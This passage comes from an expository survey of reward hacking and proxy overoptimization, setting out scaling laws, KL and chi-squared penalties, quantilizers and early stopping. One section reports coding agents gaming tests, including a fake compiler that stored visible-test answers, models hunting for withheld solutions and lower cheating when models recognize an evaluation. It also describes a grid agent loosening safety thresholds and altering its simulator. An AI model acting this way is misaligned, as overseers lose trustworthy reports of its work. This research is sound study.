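Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions. At a certain network size, the agent adopts a different strategy, and the proxy rises sharply as true reward drops. A developer who extrapolated from small networks would have little warning of the shift. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure safety.

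The declines in the other two environments depend more on which true reward one accepts. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward also subtracts a political cost for acting before people can see the danger, and some readers might prefer the larger network's policy. In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was expected cost, including hospital visits. The larger network reduced the risk by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. They justify this true reward by considering a patient with little money, but for many patients lower risk would be the better outcome.

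The second Riverraid proxy was harmless because agents could raise both the proxy and the true reward by steering better. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and scored by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they survived without shooting and earned a high proxy reward without playing the game. Increasing network size improved the average result but didn't remove this exploit.

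Pan and colleagues also tested whether the harmful proxies correlated poorly with true reward. For each network size, they ran two versions of the agent 30 times each, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where proxy reward was highest, and correlated proxy and true reward across runs. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, including some where true reward had fallen. It was usually lower in the later version, but still high. The exception was the average-speed proxy in the merging environment, where the correlation was negative and the hacking was worst. Proxy–true reward pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking.

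The correlation was therefore a useful warning in extreme cases, but a positive value didn't rule out harm. All 30 runs came from one agent, so the figure compares that agent's better runs with its worse ones. It doesn't compare that agent with another that would have merged.

### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how true reward can rise and then fall, as it did in the courier example. When each policy is again described by how often it takes each action, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the policies that never act at random. The optimizer's path turns whenever it reaches a face.

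Let R₁ be the direction of the proxy's steepest rise within this solid, R₀ the same for true reward, and n an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out through the face. The face blocks the part of R₁ that points along n, so the optimizer continues in the direction

R₁ − (R₁ · n)n

True reward then changes in proportion to

R₀ · R₁ − (R₁ · n)(R₀ · n)

The first term is positive if R₀ and R₁ form an acute angle. The second term is the part of the improvement that the face blocks. True reward falls if the second term is larger than the first. In the courier example, R₁ is (2, 1), R₀ is (2, −1), and the face is the limit on vans, so n is (1, 0). The formula gives 3 − 4 = −1, which is why true utility fell once all the vans were in use.

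In two dimensions with an acute angle between R₀ and R₁, true reward falls along a face exactly when n lies between them. The smaller the angle, the fewer faces can cause a reversal. In more dimensions, the optimizer may meet many faces and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The path therefore points further and further from the direction in which proxy reward rises fastest, which helps to explain why further optimization makes a fall in true reward more likely.

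True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, based on 30,400 data points from worlds as large as a 14-by-14 grid or 512 random situations. Each run took one of two random rewards as true utility and tested ten proxies that blended the two. The proxies ranged from almost identical to the true reward to almost unrelated, so the percentage depends on the mix of proxies tested. Reversals were less severe when agents gave less weight to the future.

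### Distance from the starting model

Nobody can map all the policies of a language model in this way. Researchers instead measure how far optimization has moved the model from where it started, usually by KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized one with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

The new model's KL divergence from the original is the average, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by how often the new model gives that answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model that chose two answers equally often now chooses one of them 90% of the time, its KL divergence from the original is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

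The calculation is simple for best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Give each possible answer a rank u, the share of the starting model's answers that score below it, and assume that no answers tie. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u]

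where E is the average over the selected answers. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers compared, n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Past the first few answers, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of human judgements, which are too expensive to collect at every stage of the experiment. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score as optimization increased.

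The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and zero as the starting model's average score, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly they turn into losses. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks:

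| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, these multiples correspond to 4 and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Best-of-n would rarely get that far in practice. If its gold score peaked at 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 answers, the whole gain would be lost at about 24 million answers.

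Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for as many as 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and allowed more optimization before the gold score peaked. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small fall in β can make the peak much higher and later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats, but with β = 0.4 it peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

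Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the optimized language model, comparing 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm, but their agents were trained on the flawed reward from the start, whereas Gao and colleagues began with language models that could already follow instructions. Two sizes are also too few to show whether a sudden shift would occur at a larger one.

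Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods, because a change in style can produce a large KL divergence without affecting a model's score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the score a lot. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike.

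Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain these falls, because with such noise true utility would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

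The gold model is only a substitute for people. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which would hide part of the harm. The experiment also cannot detect cases where human judges prefer an answer that merely looks good.

### Later measurements of learned rewards

Overoptimization also occurs in training methods that learn directly from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The study measured true utility by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent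 win rate from declining.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of answers. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL divergence, the average gain in true utility can't exceed

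σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

While K is below log(1 + 2pM), the limit grows with √K, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Beyond that point, further optimization can't raise the limit because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. Each tenfold increase in data raises that point by about 2.3 nats.

The experiments used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and treated the score from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score, as true utility. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and used to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two logarithmic rules,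 but the square root of log M fit better for the larger proxies. Adding noise that changed about a third of the preference labels made the fits slightly worse without changing the pattern.

If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Adding data from the same source therefore increases the gain slowly. The gold and proxy models in this study come from different families, which may reduce their shared mistakes, but the gold model is still a machine estimate of what people prefer.

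### Coding agents and hidden tests

A set of software tests is also a proxy for what the developer wants, a program that works, even though tests seem to avoid the problems of a learned reward because a program either passes or fails each one.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests and use it to improve their code. A second set, which they never saw, served as the measure of true utility. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

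Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates was larger on bigger projects. In the worst case, it was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Agents with stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Zhao and colleagues also tried three strategies for searching through possible programs. None solved the problem, and in several cases the gap grew as the search continued.

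Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad for some purposes because cheating and honest mistakes both produce a gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly cheating. Another might build each feature honestly but fail to make them work together. We would expect weaker models to make more honest mistakes, so the smaller gaps of stronger models show that the visible tests overstate their work less, but not that these models are less inclined to cheat.

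Some experiments record cheating separately from failure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models on an automatically checked reward and also tracked their true reward. In two of the models, true reward stopped rising at about the time cheating began, and in two others it fell. The models cheated less on harder programming problems, which the researchers attribute to cheating being harder there.

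*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the opposite pattern in recent, much larger coding models. Gui gave them 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the published solutions and internet access removed. Nearly every model still searched for the solutions, first in the project's history and sometimes elsewhere on the machine. Most of these attempts came on the hardest problems, often after honest work had stalled. The two papers may disagree because they count different things. *Countdown-Code* measures cheating among answers that passed the visible tests, while Gui counts attempts to cheat, including those that had no chance of success.

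Gui's measure applies a rule about which information a model may legitimately use, such as the existing code and its earlier history, rather than estimating the quality of the final program. Gui attributes the behaviour to training environments where the answer was available, so models learned to search for it. This would explain why models search even where there is nothing to find. But Gui didn't train models with and without such leaks, so the explanation is untested.

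### Rates in current models

AI companies publish similar tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some of these tests use tasks with no honest solution. Such tasks give a clear standard for true utility, because any model that appears to succeed must have cheated.

The table compares pairs of models on the same test. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card from the model's developer, Anthropic. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. The last row comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), in which an independent tester used environments that offer an obvious shortcut.

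| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview, 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6, 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview, 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6, 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview, 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6, 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview, 3.8% |
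| Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Taking a shortcut, average of several environments | Claude Opus 5.5, about 30% | Claude Fable 5.2, about 10% |

The newer model cheats less in every row. The rates can't be compared between rows, and they aren't estimates of how often a model cheats in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution. OpenAI's 48% rate is for GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it has in normal use.

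Broader assessments are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But its overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5's, and it was less honest under pressure than other recent models. peralice reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution as using different numbers from those in its code, and that it exploited flaws in a public coding benchmark. peralice tentatively concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is confined to more recognizable traps.

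A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. peralice added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was one environment in a study that took a couple of days, but system cards point to a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions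 that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The lower rates don't show that greater capability reduces cheating, because companies change the training at the same time. Anthropic describes removing training environments that reward bad behaviour and expanding its alignment training, while warning that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The fall in measured rates could therefore come entirely from better training, even if capability alone pushes them up. To separate the two effects, a company would need to train models of several sizes on the same data and rewards, as Pan and colleagues did with small networks, but none of the comparisons in these tables does this. The wording of a test can also matter as much as the choice of model. Without peralice's added sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1, and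 adding the sentence lowered Fable 5.2's rate by another 27 points.

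## Limiting optimization of an imperfect objective

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model's answers improved as optimization moved the model away from its starting behaviour, and then got worse. A designer who can't fix the proxy can therefore try to limit how far the optimizer moves. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance from ordinary behaviour and in what the designer has to know.

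### A price on leaving ordinary behaviour

The usual method in chatbot training charges the optimizer for KL divergence. If π₀ is the base policy and π the new one, the optimizer maximizes

E[U] − β KL

where E is the average under π, KL is the divergence of π from π₀, and β is the price of one nat. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each option y by a factor that grows with its proxy score:

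π(y) = π₀(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy's objective equals β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from this policy, so no other policy can do better. If one option scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5.

An option that never occurs under the base policy keeps a probability of zero. In the airport drive, if ordinary drivers' speeds are spread evenly between 60 and 100 km/h, lowering β moves the car towards 100 km/h, where true utility is 14, but no further. Now suppose that one ordinary trip in a thousand is at 144 km/h, where the proxy peaks.

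| Price, β | Share of trips at 144 km/h | Average true utility, V |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.1% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 12.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 12.7 |
| 1 | 51% | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 5.4 |

A moderate β gives most of the possible benefit. With a low β, dangerous trips that were rare become normal, and the result is worse than ordinary driving. The designer has to choose β without knowing the values in the last column.

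### Large proxy gains at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL price can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. With U = V + X as before, they construct a policy as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of all options that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other options to make room.

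The favoured options each score at least t, so they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the average proxy score can increase without limit.

For example, let the chance of scoring above t be 1/t³, and let c = 10. The average score rises by about 15 in every row of this table.

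| Threshold, t | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

With an exponential tail, the same recipe raises the average by about 10 and costs about 10 nats at every threshold.

If true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can't change average true utility much. The extreme proxy scores then come from error, and the designer gets a huge proxy score but no more true utility than the base policy gave.

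The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. With a heavy tail, Z is infinite, so the penalized objective has no best policy, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true utility could still rise. They expect worse results when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. Once the average score is large, the optimizer can raise it most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

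The conclusion reverses if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Average true utility then grows without limit as β falls, so the penalty only reduces it. When V and X are both standard normal, average true utility is 1/β, which is also the square root of the KL divergence.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

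Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of well over a million ordinary answers adds about the same divergence. They couldn't search every sequence, so a stronger search might still find a heavy tail.

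These results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true utility aren't independent, since answers that exploit the reward model's errors may also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

Capping the reward would remove a heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For example, real profits and losses from trading shares are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward for a trading program would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

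### A bound that depends on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues change both the measure of distance and what it compares. Let μ be the share of time that the new policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less, and let μ₀ be the same for the base policy. These shares are called occupancy measures. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E[ μ/μ₀ − 1 ]

where E is the average under the new policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it reacts far less when something rare becomes common. In the second row of the heavy-tail table, KL is 0.15 nats and χ² is about 100,000. No policy can raise the average proxy score by more than σ√χ², where σ is the score's standard deviation under the base policy. As long as σ is finite, unlimited gains at almost no cost are therefore impossible.

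Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy and true reward compared with the base policy, σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations under it, and r their correlation under it. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) ( ΔU/σ_U − √(1 − r²) √χ² )

Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from true reward.

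The weaker the correlation, the larger the remainder that an optimizer could exploit, so the penalty must be stronger. The objective that follows from the bound is

E[U] − σ_U √(1 − r²) √χ²

The weight on √χ² is 0.14σ_U when r is 0.99, 0.44σ_U when r is 0.9 and 0.87σ_U when r is 0.5.

In the airport drive, r is about 0.997 for ordinary speeds between 60 and 100 km/h. The table applies the bound to policies that choose speeds evenly from a narrower range.

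| Speeds chosen (km/h) | χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Actual gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 90 to 100 | 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 99 to 100 | 39 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 to 144 | infinite | none | not guaranteed |

The guarantee is close to the truth for a moderate change. A designer who maximized the guarantee would give up some true utility, because driving at 99 to 100 km/h is even better but has a weaker guarantee.

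Comparing occupancy measures matters when small changes in actions add up. In the glucose simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used the cost of insulin as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the two would differ for an agent that takes many steps.

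Their experiments compared several penalties, each at its best weight. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose figures in thousands. The χ² column shows the better of two versions, one that counts situations and one that counts situations and actions together.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
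|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about 16% in the pandemic simulation. KL divergence on occupancy did slightly better there, at −10.24. What the penalty compares therefore seems to matter more than which divergence it uses.

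The method assumes that the designer knows r and has a base policy that already includes good behaviour. It also needs an estimate of how often each policy does each thing, which comes from a second neural network trained to tell the two policies apart. The main objection to the experiments is that the researchers picked the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The bound can also be negative for every available departure from the base policy, in which case it gives no reason to optimize.

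### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues made the guarantee tighter. Instead of bounding the true reward, they calculated the worst it could be, given its correlation with the proxy. With u = ΔU/σ_U, and with the change in true reward again in standard deviations, the worst case is

ru − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − u²)

Their method then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case gain. If r = 0.9, u = 1 and χ² = 2, the worst case is a gain of 0.46, while Laidlaw's bound guarantees 0.43. Both formulas give a positive value exactly when u² is greater than (1 − r²)χ². The newer formula therefore guarantees improvement over the base policy for the same policies as Laidlaw's, but it changes which of them the optimizer chooses.

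A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. This rules out absurd worst cases. It also lets the designer see which weights would make the policy perform worst, and so which part of the proxy to check.

Liu and colleagues tested the first version in five environments and the second in all but the glucose and chatbot environments, where each reward has only one feature. Both versions were competitive with the earlier method on true reward. As expected, they also did better in the worst case, which the new method optimizes directly. In a more independent test, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and averaged each policy's reward over them. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the first version had the highest average and the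 smallest spread over a wide range of correlations.

Part of the improvement came from longer training of the network that estimates how unusual a behaviour is. The earlier method had barely trained this network, so its policies still spent time in situations that the base policy never visits. Training the network for longer made the earlier method safer without changing its objective.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Setting r too low sacrifices performance to protect against implausible rewards, and setting it too high loses the guarantee. The version with known features also did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from the list. An omitted cost is therefore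 a problem for this method too, unless the designer uses the version without features.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the q-quantilizer, a method that needs no correlation. It ranks ordinary actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the concern behind it as a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

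Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If the hidden cost averages k under ordinary behaviour, its average under the quantilizer is therefore at most

Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = k/q

With q = 0.01 and k = 0.1, the limit on average cost is 0.1/0.01 = 10. Suppose the ordinary average of 0.1 comes from a disaster that costs 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 actions. The quantilizer can cause it at most once in 100 actions, and reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by proxy score. If the disasters are unrelated to the score, the average cost stays at 0.1.

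The next table assumes that proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in the same units as the cost.

| Fraction, q | Average proxy score | Limit on average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100 |

Each tenfold reduction in q adds less to the score than the one before and multiplies the possible cost by ten. The guaranteed total, which is the score minus the limit on cost, peaks at about 0.9, when the quantilizer picks from roughly the top fifth. A designer who relied only on the guarantee would therefore optimize very little.

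Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilization has the best guarantee. Carey splits true utility into the proxy and a hidden part that can be a cost or a benefit, and assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k in human demonstrations.

| What the hidden part can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited cost, limited or no benefit | Quantilizing |
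| Limited cost, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating |
| Unlimited cost, unlimited benefit | Imitating |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harm in the average. If some ordinary actions do enormous unmeasured good, others could do enormous harm while the average stays above −k, and the quantilizer might choose only the harmful ones. Even allowing hidden benefits of at most 1 per action raises the possible loss at q = 0.01 and k = 0.1 from 10 to 109.

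When hidden costs have a limit, both the quantilizer and the maximizer might incur costs up to that limit, but the maximizer gets the highest proxy score. Imitating is better if the limit is high enough to outweigh that advantage.

Carey also ran experiments in three games. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, but the proxy measured how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. The third used pinball scores and penalized a trick in which the player traps the ball between bumpers. In all three games, maximizers exploited the proxy and quantilizers did better.

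Quantilizing did much better than plain imitation only for the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Only pinball satisfied the conditions of the quantilizer's guarantee, so the experiments don't show that the guarantee predicts success. The programs learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, and a quantilizer that imitates only the best of them has even fewer to learn from.

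*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is probably safe, even if nobody has checked the apples. But the essay also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Ordinary behaviour may include rare disasters that score highly on the proxy. For example, if one in a thousand trips to the airport is at 144 km/h, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 drives at that speed 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 does so on every trip.

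Ordinary behaviour may also include too few good actions. If one ordinary plan in a million would work, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Choosing it reliably takes q = 0.000001, which raises the limit on hidden cost from 10 to 100,000. Repeated choices add to the problem, because two separate choices at q = 0.01 can make some pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour, and the harm may depend on the pair. The designer can quantilize whole plans instead of single actions, but then needs a trusted supply of them.

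### Stopping before true utility falls

A designer can also leave the objective alone and end the optimization early. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop, using their picture of an optimizer that moves in straight stretches through the space of policies. R₁ is again the direction of the proxy's steepest rise, and θ is now the largest angle that the designer believes could separate it from the direction of true reward. The optimizer should stop when

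(gain in proxy)/(distance moved) < |R₁| sin θ

Along a stretch at an angle φ to R₁, reward under R₁ increases by |R₁| cos φ per unit of distance. If φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently cos φ < sin θ, some possible true reward decreases along that stretch.

In the courier example, R₁ is (2, 1) and θ is 53 degrees, so |R₁| is 2.24 and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance while the firm has spare vans. Once all the vans are in use, it rises by only 1, which is below the threshold, so the optimizer stops. True utility there is 1.4, the highest on the optimizer's path. If the designer had believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.76, and the optimizer would have continued and ended with a true utility of 1.0.

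If the designer's θ is large enough, the rule provably prevents true reward from falling, and it did so in all of the experiments. It also gives the best worst case of any stopping point on the path. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The optimizer stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most others would keep rising. For example, if pressing the drivers harder did no harm, the courier firm would still stop at 2.6 when it could have reached 3.0. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

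The main objection is that the designer has to know the angle θ, and an estimate that is too low may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action, which is hard to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than the reward lost by following it.

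### Revising the proxy along the way

Stopping optimization gives up any gains that a better proxy could still achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed that the designer instead give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. Each proxy is accurate near the current state, and the robot optimizes it until the next update. This builds on their result that a proxy that includes the most sensitive attributes is safe for small changes.

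In the recommender example, true utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. A designer who checked then would see that diversity and well-being were about to become more valuable and add them to the proxy. If the next check came only when revenue and quality had reached 6, true utility would have fallen to 19.5. If it came at 7, the entire gain would be lost. More frequent checks reduce the loss but take more of the designer's time.

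The scheme assumes only that the designer can tell which attributes matter most at present, not that they can value every possible world. Even this is demanding, because well-being is so hard to measure that the designer may not notice it falling. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the next meeting to come in time.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction learned from people's preferences between pairs of the agent's behaviours. In traffic, the correction would mainly have to lower the reward for keeping cars stopped on a ramp. In tests, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, perhaps because a few such corrections are enough. It assumes that people can recognize harmful behaviour, and that the agent's exploits can show up somewhere harmless,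 such as a simulator.

Critics doubt that a designer can ever finish repairing a proxy objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once someone has found it, but argues that a capable agent has too many other failures to choose from. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The proxy rewards reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes.

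### How much a safe proxy has to specify

The same paper, from March 2026, tries to measure how much a designer would have to specify in advance. It considers a proxy that judges only outcomes and stays fixed while a very capable agent learns how the world works. It compares the result with two reference points:

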